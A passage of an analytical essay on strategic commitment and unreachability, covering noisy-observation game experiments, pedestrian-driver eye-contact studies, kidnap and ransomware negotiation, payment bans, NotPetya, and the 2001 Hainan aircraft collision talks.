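A letter can also arrive and mislead its reader. The seller may mistake a binding offer for an opening bid, or the reverse. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) argues that even slight errors remove the first-mover advantage. The argument is easiest to follow in a game from Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), adapted from one of Bagwell's examples. The first player acts tough or soft, and the second gives way or resists.

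| | Second player gives way | Second player resists |
|---|---|---|
| **First player is tough** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **First player is soft** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the second player can see the first player's choice, the second gives way to a tough player and resists a soft one, so the first player chooses to be tough and gets 4.80. If the second player cannot see the choice, the first player does better by being soft whatever the second does. The second player knows this and resists, so the first player gets only 3.20.

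Now suppose that the second player receives a report of the first player's choice that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the second player is certain that the first will be tough, they will treat a report of softness as an error and give way regardless. But the first player could then get 6.40 by being soft, so the second player has no reason to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises has a soft first player and a resisting second player.

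Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In Huck and Müller's game with 1 percent noise, there is an equilibrium in which the first player is tough 99 percent of the time. A report of softness is then equally likely to be true or false. The second player resists about half the time after such a report, which is just enough to stop the first player from being soft more often. The first player's expected payoff is about 4.78, almost the full 4.80, and even with 10 percent noise it is 4.60. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to larger groups. For almost all payoffs, small noise leaves at least one outcome close to an equilibrium of the noiseless game.

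Noise does less damage in Chicken. It does not eliminate the equilibrium in which A goes straight and B yields, because that equilibrium exists even when neither can see the other.

B could still dismiss a real commitment as an error, but only if B were already very confident that A would yield. The seller in the earlier example should give in if the buyer is more likely than not to be committed. If the seller misreads one letter in ten, a letter that appears to be binding should persuade the seller to accept if the seller put the chance of a binding offer above 10 percent before opening it. If the seller misreads one in a hundred, a prior chance of just over 1 percent is enough.

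Even clear letters may have no effect if reading them takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* concludes that, in many standard games, moving first brings no benefit if second players must give up a small part of their payoff to observe the first player's choice. A second player who already knows what the first will do has no reason to look, and the first player cannot influence someone who does not look. The benefit returns when the players are not perfectly rational.

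### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. They divided the students into three groups of 40, with 20 first players in each. Reports were always accurate in one group, wrong 1 percent of the time in another, and wrong 10 percent of the time in the third. Everyone played five rounds for money and never met the same partner twice. To show that the errors were random, the experimenters had the students draw numbered chips from an urn of 100.

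| Round | Tough choices out of 20, no errors | Tough choices out of 20, 1% errors | Tough choices out of 20, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

In the first round with 10 percent errors, 13 of the 20 first players gave up their advantage, which fits Bagwell's argument. But more of the students chose to be tough as they gained experience, and 14 did by the fifth round. With 1 percent errors, 19 of the 20 were tough by the end. Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens had suggested.

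Oddly, the group with perfect reports finished with fewer tough choices than the group with 1 percent errors. Huck and Müller thought these students had grown bored with the simple game and were trying something different. They also considered that some first players may have wanted to even out the earnings.

In the group with perfect reports, second players who knew for certain that the first player had been tough still refused to give way in 8 of 77 cases, and one student was responsible for half of them. Resisting cost the second player 1.60 and the first player 3.20. At that rate of refusal, being tough still earned about 4.47 on average, well above the 3.20 from being soft against someone who resists.

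These students were choosing between labelled options, with no buyer or seller who might seem to be taking unfair advantage. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studied commitment in a bargaining experiment, where people have more cause for resentment. The journal version (2026) considers four explanations for how people behaved, two of which fit the results: reciprocity, which means returning kind or unkind treatment, and a concern that both sides should have equal opportunities. A seller with that concern might accept a low price from a buyer after a fair race to commit first, but refuse the same price if only the buyer had been able to leave town.

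## Pedestrians and drivers who do not look

Schelling observes that if a motorist evidently sees a traffic policeman's signal to stop and ignores it, the policeman has to give him a ticket. If the motorist avoids looking and drives on, he seems merely stupid, and the policeman has little reason to leave his post. Children avoid a parent's warning glance for the same reason. The policeman can also benefit from looking away, because he doesn't have to chase a defiant driver he hasn't seen.

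A motorist who looks away from a policeman is unreachable but not committed, because he can still brake. Looking away protects him from the policeman, who is committed to punishing defiance, but it doesn't prove to other drivers that he won't stop.

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* takes a much older example from the chariot race in Homer's *Iliad*. Antilochos drew level with Menelaos where the track narrowed. Menelaos shouted at him to hold back before they both crashed, but Antilochos whipped his horses on as if he had not heard, and Menelaos slowed down to avoid a collision. Antilochos was pretending to be unreachable, and was committed only in that he was going too fast to stop in time. Afterwards, Menelaos challenged him to swear that he had not used a trick on purpose. Antilochos would not swear and gave up his prize, a mare, which Menelaos then let him keep.

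The protesters who lie down in front of a bulldozer are committed but reachable. They can see the machine and hear the operator shouting, but they can no longer get out of the way in time. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the same explanation for how Gandhi's followers stopped trains by lying on the tracks. The explanation fits trains less well, because a fast train takes so long to stop that the driver must brake while the people on the track could still get up. The driver has to guess whether they will, and even a small chance that they won't is reason enough to brake.

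A tank crew facing a riot has a similar problem, because few people would expect it to fire machine guns just to protect the tank. Schelling notes that American tanks used against riots had bumpers that gave a mild electric shock, a threat that was easier to believe.

He also mentions people who cross busy streets against the lights and deter truck drivers by walking in front of them, even though the pedestrians would be hurt far more in a collision. A pedestrian who does this without looking is unreachable as well as partly committed. Several experiments have tested whether drivers are more likely to give way to pedestrians who do not look.

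### Does looking away make drivers stop?

Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi (1975) measured how much ordinary drivers slowed down when trained pedestrians started to cross in front of them, in 960 trials at two sites. They tested every combination of crossing type, the car's distance and speed, the number of pedestrians, and whether the pedestrian looked at the car, so that they could separate the effects.

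In *Conditions that influence drivers’ yielding behaviour*, by Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, the pedestrian's instructions in the looking condition were to watch the oncoming car continuously and try to make eye contact with the driver. In the other condition, he was to pretend to be busy with a wallet or a piece of paper, then set off looking straight ahead at the far side of the road.

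Drivers slowed down or stopped more for pedestrians who did not look. The difference was in the same direction at both sites but statistically significant at only one. Neither the study's abstract nor the account by Bourquin and colleagues gives the size of the difference. Drivers also gave way more when they were further away or approaching more slowly, which is when they could most easily avoid a collision.

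Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) found the opposite in a study of 2,560 drivers at four crossings. Their four pedestrians waited on the pavement until a car approached, then looked either at the driver's face or just above the driver's head (Association for Psychological Science, *Safe Crossings*). When the pedestrian sought eye contact, 67.7 percent of drivers stopped, compared with 55.1 percent when the pedestrian did not (*Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety*, 2022).

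*Safe Crossings* instead reports that 55 percent of drivers did *not* stop when there was no eye contact, which would mean that only 45 percent stopped. This cannot be right if the two conditions were the same size, as the procedure implies, because the overall stopping rate would then be about 56 percent. The same article reports that 58 percent of drivers stopped for men and 65 percent for women, so the overall rate must be at least 58 percent.

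Ren, Jiang and Wang recorded 3,000 drivers in Beijing passing a pedestrian who stood at the roadside and never tried to cross (*Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians’ eye Contact on Drivers’ Comfort Boundary*, 2016). About half of the drivers began slowing at least 30 metres away when the pedestrian tried to make eye contact, compared with a quarter when the pedestrian looked above the car. But only ten drivers stopped, three with eye contact and seven without it.

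It is not certain that any of these drivers met the pedestrian's eyes. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier studies had assumed eye contact rather than measured it. The pedestrians also knew when they were supposed to be looking, and may have unintentionally stood or moved differently.

### At the kerb and in the road

The results may conflict because Katz's pedestrians had started to cross, whereas those in the French and Chinese studies were waiting. A driver can use a pedestrian's gaze to judge whether the person wants to cross and whether they have noticed the car. Someone at the kerb who stares at an approaching car probably wants to cross, while someone looking elsewhere may be waiting for a friend. Once a person has stepped into the road, the driver knows they are crossing and mainly needs to know whether they will stop.

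Suppose that looking at the car makes a driver three times as likely to think that a person at the kerb wants to cross, but halves the chance that someone who wants to cross will walk in front of the car. With some invented numbers, the driver might reason as follows:

| Pedestrian | Chance they want to cross | Chance they then walk in front of the car | Risk if the driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
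| At the kerb, looking away | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| At the kerb, looking at the car | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| In the road, looking away | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| In the road, looking at the car | 100% | 10% | 10% |

When a pedestrian looks at the car, the driver therefore has more reason to slow down if the pedestrian is still at the kerb, but less reason if they are already in the road. Only a pedestrian who has set off without looking seems to have left the driver the last clear chance to avoid a collision.

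The procedures fit this explanation, but neither study tests it, because Katz's pedestrians always started to cross and Guéguen's always waited. The experiments were also forty years apart, and one measured changes in speed while the other measured complete stops. Guéguen and colleagues suggest that drivers may have taken a stare as an order to stop, or that a moment of contact made them friendlier. Either could influence a driver who saw no risk of a collision. *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety* describes a later French experiment in which 62.9 percent of drivers stopped when the pedestrian smiled as well as seeking eye contact, and 50.1 percent stopped when the pedestrian's expression was neutral. This supports the idea that friendliness matters.

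Bourquin and colleagues came closer to comparing the two situations. One of the experimenters posed as a blind pedestrian with a long white cane at a roundabout in Kalamazoo, Michigan. At the exit, where drivers were least likely to give way, they got these results:

| What the pedestrian did | Drivers who yielded when he faced ahead | Drivers who yielded when he faced the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stood at the kerb with the cane | 10% | 10% |
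| Stood at the kerb with the cane and raised a hand | 65% | 80% |
| Took one step into the road, swinging the cane | 100% | 80% |

When the pedestrian raised a hand at the kerb, drivers yielded more often if he faced the car, and when he stepped into the road, they yielded less often if he faced it, as the explanation predicts. However, the last two rows rest on only 60 trials, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The roundabout experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate effect. A white cane may also convince drivers that the pedestrian can't see them whichever way he is facing, so turning his head should matter less than it would for a sighted person.

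The step made a much bigger difference. Nine out of ten drivers ignored a man who visibly could not see them but stayed on the kerb, whereas every driver yielded when he faced ahead and stepped into the road. The step did not fully commit him, because he could have stepped back. Raising a hand also worked well, even though it is an attempt to communicate and commits the pedestrian to nothing.

Bourquin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which drivers at crossings without signals gave way significantly more often to a pedestrian who moved into the street using a white cane than to one without a cane. The cane also worked better than a bright flag or an orange reflective vest, so it did more than make the pedestrian easier to notice. Drivers may have realised that a blind person could not react to them, or may simply have been more considerate.

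### Pedestrians absorbed in their phones

Someone crossing the road while reading a phone resembles Katz's pedestrian with the wallet, except that the distraction is usually real. In Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos's *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), pedestrians showed some form of attention in more than 90 percent of cases at the point of crossing, most often by looking towards approaching vehicles. If almost everyone looks, a person who doesn't has probably not noticed the car, so drivers have good reason to take the distraction seriously. This would also make a pedestrian who was only pretending to be distracted more convincing.

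UBC's *Texting while walking puts pedestrians in danger* (2024) reports on a study that used computer vision to analyse video from two busy junctions in Vancouver. Drivers often slowed as they approached people who were texting, reading, talking on the phone or listening to music. Undistracted pedestrians kept further from vehicles, yielded to them more often and adjusted their speed when necessary. Distraction could make encounters with vehicles and near misses 45 percent more severe.

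Drivers therefore took on some of the burden of avoiding a collision, but they did not make up for all of the pedestrians' inattention. The people observed in the study had chosen to use their phones, and they may also be less careful in other ways.

*Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections* (2023) reviews a study in which drivers tended to yield more to pedestrians who were not using a phone, to those who made a hand gesture and to those who walked briskly towards the crossing. The phone result could differ from Vancouver's because a person standing at the kerb with a phone may not seem to want to cross, but the review does not separate people who were waiting from those already in the road.

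Evidence about injuries is harder to interpret. Nasar and Troyer estimated in 2013 that 1,506 pedestrian injuries in 2010 involved mobile devices, and found an upward trend. Working out how much phones add to the risk would also require knowing how often people use them while walking and how many of these injuries would have happened anyway.

Even a tiny additional risk could outweigh the benefit to the pedestrian. Suppose not looking saves ten seconds at a crossing and the pedestrian has forty years left to live. If the only aim is to save time, not looking loses more time than it saves, on average, once it raises the chance of being killed by more than about 1 in 126 million, which is the ratio of ten seconds to forty years.

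A pedestrian who isn't watching also gives up the chance to correct the driver's mistake by stepping back if the car doesn't slow down, and so depends entirely on the driver. In their trials at junctions with traffic lights, Bourquin and colleagues noticed that drivers who seemed to be looking at mobile devices tended not to yield. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone as well, neither can react to the other. New York City Department of Transportation's *Distraction Shouldn't Be Deadly* (2019) explains that a 2017 New York State law required the city to report on its efforts to teach pedestrians about the dangers of distraction and drivers about the need to watch for distracted pedestrians.

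### Can pedestrians see where a driver is looking?

A driver who wants pedestrians to wait could try looking away from them. But pedestrians can respond only if they can see where the driver is looking, and AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, found that they usually can't. They showed people photographs of a car in nine lighting conditions and at distances from 5 to 30 metres. In one experiment, they asked 180 participants where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91 percent of the answers were "can't see", and even at 5 metres the figure was 60 percent. When participants did say where the driver was looking, they were right only about 60 percent of the time.

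The share of participants who believed that pedestrians could make eye contact through a windscreen fell from 79 percent before the experiments to 53 percent afterwards. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 15 metres in about 1.3 seconds, so a pedestrian who can't see the driver's eyes until the car is that close has almost certainly already decided whether to cross. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians rely on the car's movement rather than eye contact.

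This is a strong objection to the idea that drivers can win by looking away, but it has little bearing on pedestrians who do so. The participants looked into a car through its windscreen, whereas a driver looks out at someone standing in the open. From a distance, a driver may be unable to see a pedestrian's eyes, but can often see a turned head or a phone held in front of the face.

When pedestrians can see the driver clearly, a lack of eye contact makes them more cautious. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers’ eye contact on pedestrians’ perceived safety*, showed 1,835 people computer-generated videos of an approaching car and asked them to hold down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They held it down 50 percent of the time when the driver made eye contact and 31 percent when he did not. The car's low initial speed of 13 kilometres per hour and the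 zoomed-in view made an effect more likely, but the car's movement still mattered more than the driver's gaze.

Feeling less safe does not necessarily change what pedestrians do. Onkhar and colleagues describe an experiment with 65 people. They felt safer crossing in front of a driver who made eye contact than in front of one reading a newspaper, but there was no significant difference in when they started to cross.

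## Kidnapping and ransomware when one side cannot be contacted

A kidnapping can last for months, whereas a driver and a pedestrian meet for a few seconds and rarely need to speak. The two sides have to communicate to end a kidnapping, but either might still try to gain by becoming unreachable. A kidnapper could phone a family, demand $50,000 by Friday and then destroy the phone. The family could no longer bargain or ask for more time, and if they believed the threat, they would have a strong reason to pay.

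A family could also use the tactic defensively, by making sure a kidnapper would have nobody to send a demand to. A kidnapper who knew this in advance would have no reason to take a hostage.

### Before and after the abduction

Schelling remarks in a footnote that a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom without some way to communicate with the victim's friends or relatives, just as a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. He suggests a law that would immediately confine everyone close to the victim, but admits it may be impractical. The confinement would begin after the abduction, but kidnappers would know about the law beforehand, which fits his rule that one side must become unavailable before the other commits itself.

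Suppose a kidnapping costs the kidnapper the equivalent of $10,000 in preparation and risk, and the ransom would be $50,000. The crime is worth attempting only if the chance of payment is greater than one in five. Once the kidnapper has the hostage, the $10,000 is spent. If guarding the hostage costs $500 a day, the kidnapper should keep trying to reach the family as long as each extra day adds more than one percentage point to the chance of payment. A family that becomes unreachable at this stage may only prolong the captivity.

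It may also put the hostage in more danger, because a hostage who cannot bring in a ransom is still a witness. Schelling points out that both kidnapper and prisoner may want a deal in which the prisoner goes free and tells nobody, but the prisoner has no easy way to make that promise binding. He suggests, among other things, that the prisoner do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then use it for blackmail.

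### Why kidnappers have to stay in touch

In Chicken, a driver who swerves prevents the collision whatever the other driver does, but a family that pays a ransom still depends on the kidnapper to release the hostage. A kidnapper who disappears has therefore not fully left the last clear chance with the family. For the threat to work, the family must believe that the hostage will die if they don't pay and live if they do, and the kidnapper's silence makes it harder to believe that paying will save the hostage.

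Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, describes the practical difficulties of ransoming a hostage in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016). The family's advisers have to find out whether the caller has a live hostage. The two sides must agree on a price while knowing very little about what the other would accept. Police, thieves or a rival gang may intercept the money, and even after payment nothing forces the kidnappers to let the hostage go. A single message can't resolve all these problems. Kidnappers also have to protect their reputation. One of them said that nobody negotiates with a kidnapper who is known for killing hostages.

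An automatic release would reduce the need for contact. This is easier to arrange with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts or steals data so that criminals can demand a ransom, than with a kidnapping. In principle, a program could supply the decryption key as soon as the payment arrived, and its author could then disappear. The victim would still need some reason to trust the program.

### Who gains from delay

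Cutting off contact is risky, but answering slowly can help the family. Shortland explains in The Conversation that kidnappers release a hostage when they expect the next increase in the offer to be less than the cost of waiting for it. Suppose guarding the hostage costs $1,500 a week. The family offers $8,000 after one week and then adds $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000 in the following weeks. The kidnappers will wait for the $2,000 but not for the last $1,000, so they settle for $14,000 after three weeks. If the family takes two weeks over each offer, waiting for the $2,000 would cost the kidnappers $3,000, so they settle for $12,000 after four weeks. The family saves $2,000, but the hostage spends an extra week in captivity.

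Delay affects opportunistic kidnappers and professionals differently. Shortland (2019) explains in *Held to ransom* that opportunists who learn that the money will take time often drive the hostage to a cash machine and take what they can get. They fear the police, and they fear whoever controls the territory even more. Professionals can hold out for longer and use threats to get more. Kidnap insurers' consultants advise families never to raise an offer in response to a threat, because the kidnappers would repeat the threat and become more violent. They tell families to change the subject instead, which is very hard when a relative is begging for their life.

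Offering too little is also risky. In Selten's (1976) *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping*, the kidnapper may kill the hostage if the counter-offer is too low. *The Price of a Life*, a chapter of Shortland's book on kidnapping, describes how families have to convince kidnappers that the family's money has run out. Relatives may start to distrust a negotiator who they believe is saving money at the hostage's expense, although Shortland considers this conflict of interest an illusion.

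Employers use unavailability in a more limited way. Firms with kidnap insurance do not tell their staff about it, so a hostage cannot reveal it under pressure. Unless the kidnappers already know how much money the hostage has, Shortland recommends that a relatively poor party, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary, negotiate with them. This gives the kidnappers someone to talk to other than the party with the most money.

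Shortland reported in 2016 that about 98 percent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings came home safely, and in 2019 put the figure at more than 97 percent for cases that professionals handled. Most insured negotiations ended in less than a week. These figures do not show how the same hostages would have fared without professional help. Families without insurance may face different kidnappers, and insurers keep the details of their cases confidential.

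A quick payment may help one family but make things worse for the next. For decades, Somali pirates had hijacked a few ships a year and released the hostages for low six-figure sums. When nervous negotiators began offering millions to speed up releases, piracy escalated until it threatened global trade. In the Niger Delta, by contrast, kidnappers for many years reliably returned hostages within a week for about $10,000. Insurers try to keep ransoms low enough that kidnappers barely break even. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) attributes much of their success to Lloyd's of London, the only source of kidnap insurance, whose members all follow the same procedures.

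### Governments that refuse to pay

A government that announces it will never pay a ransom is trying to commit itself, but it is still reachable, so it can hear the demand and could change its mind. The G7 countries and the United Nations have adopted policies against concessions to terrorists, but Atlas Institute (2020) notes that many countries do not follow them. Shortland finds that governments often give in despite their public commitments, partly because they have no obvious limit on what they can spend.

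This inconsistency endangers hostages from countries that do refuse. According to Shortland, terrorists often torture or kill these hostages to pressure other governments in parallel negotiations. A hostage can therefore be valuable to kidnappers even if everyone believes that the hostage's own government will never pay. In *Closing the Gap*, Shortland and a colleague support a genuine refusal to pay as a long-term aim, but argue that in the meantime private firms should take over responsibility for ransoms from governments.

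Under a 1991 Italian law, the authorities freeze the assets of a hostage's close relatives. The family can still talk to the kidnappers but, at least in theory, has nothing to give them. Schelling describes the same kind of protection in time locks on bank vaults and in trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the locks. A robber gains little by threatening someone who cannot comply. However, the relatives may be able to borrow from friends, and they can avoid the freeze by not reporting the kidnapping.

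This makes it difficult to tell whether such laws work. Suppose a country has 25 kidnappings a year and families report 80 percent of them, so the police record 20. If a freeze leaves the number of kidnappings unchanged but cuts reporting to 48 percent, the police will record 12, an apparent fall of 40 percent. Recorded deaths can also make kidnapping look deadlier than it is, if families who quietly pay and get the hostage back are the least likely to go to the police. In Italy, kidnappings had in any case fallen far below their 1970s peak before the law came in.

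### Bans on ransomware payments

North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying ransomware attackers in November 2021. The law, part of the General Assembly's *Various Technology Regulations*, also forbids them to "otherwise communicate" with the attackers. A state official quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) said there were no exceptions. Florida followed in 2022 with a ban on paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand.

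A ban on replying to extortionists doesn't stop them from sending demands. In December 2024, a data breach at PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, affected more than 62 million people. The company paid a hacker to delete the stolen data, but a hacker then tried to extort public schools in North Carolina as well, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction told schools not to engage, because the state's 2021 law prohibited it. The department read the law broadly, since the law describes attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it.

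The department also said PowerSchool's assurance that the data had been destroyed had "proven to be incorrect", K-12 Dive reported. A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it, but has no reliable way to check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file.

The ban's early results were inconclusive. Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) reports that attackers hit ten public bodies in North Carolina in the first half of 2022 and that none paid. Attacks were up on 2021 but below their peak of 17 in 2020. These numbers are too small to distinguish the law's effect from chance or from the upward national trend. John Stark, a cybersecurity consultant, doubted that attackers knew about individual state laws, since many send malicious emails indiscriminately.

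Attackers who know about a ban may still have a reason to ignore it. Brett Callow of the security company Emsisoft argued in The Record's article that if gangs stopped attacking states with bans, other states would adopt bans too. The gangs therefore benefit as a group from continuing, even if they earn nothing from these attacks. But each gang spends its own time and money on an attack and shares the benefit with its competitors, so this incentive may be weak unless attacks take very little of either.

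Victims may also break the law and pay. If paying a $1 million ransom would save a hospital $5 million, a fine of less than $4 million would not deter it from paying, even if the authorities were certain to find out. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, warned that attackers could blackmail a victim again by threatening to reveal a secret payment.

The Ransomware Task Force, an expert group, could not agree whether to recommend a ban on ransom payments. *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later* reports that Megan Stifel of the task force said a ban could "begin a game of chicken" with attackers and with victims willing to pay in secret. The attackers would bet that a victim in serious trouble would pay anyway. IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* reports that the task force has also argued that an immediate ban in the United States would do more harm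 than good because most organisations are not ready to recover from an attack.

### The British plan

On 3 December 2026, the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The measures will form part of the National Security Bill, so they are not yet law (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The announcement does not mention a ban on contact.

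Other organisations will still be able to pay. Medium and large ones will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but will have to disclose a payment only after making it. Martin (2026) points out in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that an earlier proposal would have required victims to notify officials before paying, so that the government could block some payments. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying statement to Parliament mentions this requirement.

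For security reasons, the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators it bars from paying ransoms. Attackers can recognise a hospital or a council, but they may not know whether a particular company is on the list. Suppose the average attack on a company brings in $50,000, and the government secretly bars one company in ten from paying. The attackers' expected income falls to $45,000 per company, whichever they choose, so they have no more reason to avoid the barred companies than any others. If the list were public and everyone obeyed the ban, attackers would expect nothing from the companies on it and could attack others instead.

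Lower expected income does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. The research company Chainalysis found that only 28 percent of ransomware victims paid in 2025, the lowest share it had recorded, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by half. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* puts total payments at about $820 million, close to the $813 million that Chainalysis initially counted for 2024, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Gangs may have responded to the lower income by attacking more often, but more attacks could also have brought in victims who were less willing to pay. The data are also poor. Stifel noted that nobody has publicly identified the organisation that made the largest known payment, of $75 million.

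### NotPetya and the closed mailbox

On 27 June 2017, malware that became known as NotPetya spread through businesses around the world. It displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. According to TechSpot, victims then had to email the attackers their bitcoin wallet ID and a 60-character code, so that the attackers could tell who had paid and which key to send.

The email address was with Posteo, a German provider, which blocked the account that same day. Victims could still send bitcoin, but they could not tell the attackers which computer the payment was for. Boing Boing's *Ransomware crook's email provider shuts down account* (2017) predicted that victims would probably never see their files again. About 45 victims had paid just over $10,000 in total, according to crypto.news' *Ransomware Victims Pay $9,000 in Bitcoin, Receive No Decryption Keys*.

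With ordinary ransomware, closing the mailbox at this point could have been disastrous for the victims. A kidnapper who loses contact with a family can still release the hostage, but encrypted files stay encrypted unless someone supplies the key. The attackers had no other way to send it, so blocking the account would have left neither side able to recover the data.

Posteo later said that it had blocked the account at midday, before the attack spread. People whose computers were infected that afternoon therefore received the demand after the channel had closed. The block did not protect them, because the program was already spreading by itself with the old address written into it.

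The block probably did the victims little harm. Posteo's statement, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *Email green, secure, simple and ad-free*, cites analyses by the security companies Kaspersky and Comae Technologies, which found that NotPetya deleted data instead of encrypting it, so no key could have restored the files. The attackers never replaced the blocked address and apparently weren't trying to make money. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency told reporters that production at some German firms had stopped for more than a week (Fortune, 2017).

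Blocking the account may have saved some people $300 by making it clear that payment was pointless. But Posteo blocked it before these analyses appeared. If the keys had existed, blocking the account to stop the attackers from profiting would have left some victims unable to recover their data.

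## Leaders who stop answering in a crisis

Posteo explained publicly why it had closed the NotPetya attackers' mailbox, but when a government stops answering the telephone in a crisis, the caller usually has to guess why. Its leaders may want to leave it to the other side to prevent a clash. They may not have decided what to say, or the person who picks up may lack the authority to say it. They may also be refusing to talk as a punishment or protest.

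Leaders who ignore a call are rarely as unreachable as Schelling's buyer at sea. They can still follow the news, the caller's public statements and intelligence reports, so the caller can commit publicly and expect them to hear of it. Ignoring a call can shift the last clear chance to the other side only if the leaders have also committed themselves and the other side can prevent the disaster without their help.

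During the first few hours, the caller hears the same ringing tone whatever the reason. Other evidence can help to separate the explanations:

| Reason for the silence | When it starts | What else one would expect to see | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the burden | When the leaders commit themselves | A clear demand, and no other way to negotiate | The other side gives way |
| No decision, or no authority | Just after a surprise | Conflicting internal reports, and officials who promise to call back | A decision, with or without a concession |
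| Punishment or protest | After something the other side did | A public complaint, while other contacts may continue | A gesture, or the passing of time |

Suppose a caller initially puts the chance that an unanswered phone means burden-shifting at 20 percent, indecision at 50 percent and protest at 30 percent. If the phone would go unanswered on the first day 90 percent of the time under each explanation, the silence doesn't change these estimates. Then the other government calls back on the second day without having received any concession. If the probability of this is 10 percent under burden-shifting, 70 percent under indecision and 20 percent under protest, the estimates become about 5, 81 and 14 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a caller can learn more from how a silence ends than from the silence itself.

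### The collision off Hainan

On the morning of 1 April 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, a propeller-driven surveillance plane, about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed, and searchers never found its pilot, Wang Wei. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island, where China detained the 24 crew members. The United States wanted the crew and the plane back without apologising, while China wanted it to accept full responsibility, apologise and stop its surveillance flights along the Chinese coast.

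The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) that the foreign ministry was not taking the embassy's calls. Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, remembered that nobody in the Chinese leadership seemed to be available that Sunday. He said in the interview on which ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) is based that the Americans later heard most of the leaders had been out of town planting trees. An assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, received Prueher that evening, at about seven by Johnson's account and after nine by Prueher's.

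The delay hurt China, because the US Pacific Command published its own short account at three in the afternoon, about seven hours before China announced the collision. Johnson recalled that Chinese officials resented this and thought the two governments should have handled the matter at a much higher level. But the Americans could not get higher-level contact. Dennis Wilder, who led the CIA's analysis of China, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, would not come to the phone, and neither would the foreign or defence minister.

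Much of the evidence points to indecision. Admiral Dennis Blair, who headed the Pacific Command, later attended a seminar in Beijing where Chinese participants confirmed that officials hadn't worked out what to do. He also learned there that Beijing had received five contradictory reports of the collision from Hainan. Ted Gong, an American consular officer sent to the island, remembered local officials telling him they had no telephone line to Beijing. The foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, was changing planes in Nice when he heard the news and did not get back until 3 April, according to his *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009).

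These are mostly recollections, some 25 years old, and Chinese officials may have found it easier to admit to confusion than to a deliberate snub. Domestic politics probably also played a part. Wilder believed that Jiang needed time to mourn the pilot publicly before he could settle. He advised the White House to say as little as possible and wait, which would have been poor advice if China had been holding out until the Americans gave way.

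Johnson thought the leadership had not delegated the problem, and that progress almost stopped when Jiang left for Latin America on 4 April. Tang's memoir contradicts this. Jiang put Hu Jintao, then vice-president, in charge before leaving, and Zhou and Prueher held eleven rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April. Johnson linked the breakthrough to Jiang's return around 9 April, but the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) notes that Jiang was not due back until 17 April.

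During these talks the Americans produced six drafts of a letter. According to Tang, they said that President Bush had approved the third and that they would make no further changes. China sent it back the next morning and had a fourth draft by noon. The Americans were trying to commit themselves to the third draft, but they were still negotiating and wanted their crew back, so the Chinese negotiators could test the commitment by refusing. The fourth draft set a deadline of 7 May for the return of the plane. The Americans dropped the deadline in the fifth, which also used the words "very sorry".

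The final version, Prueher's *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001), said the Americans were very sorry for the loss of the pilot and for the unauthorised landing, but did not accept blame for the collision. Tang called it an apology, the Americans said it was not one, and the crew flew home on 12 April. The surveillance flights resumed after a pause.

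Tang credits Chinese pressure with forcing the United States to yield, and the wording did move much closer to what China had asked for. But the pressure came from holding the 24 crew members, and China applied it by talking. When Tang decided on 4 April that the Americans needed more pressure, he called Prueher in for a meeting. Silence alone could not have left the last clear chance with the United States, because only China could release the crew.

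### The call after the balloon

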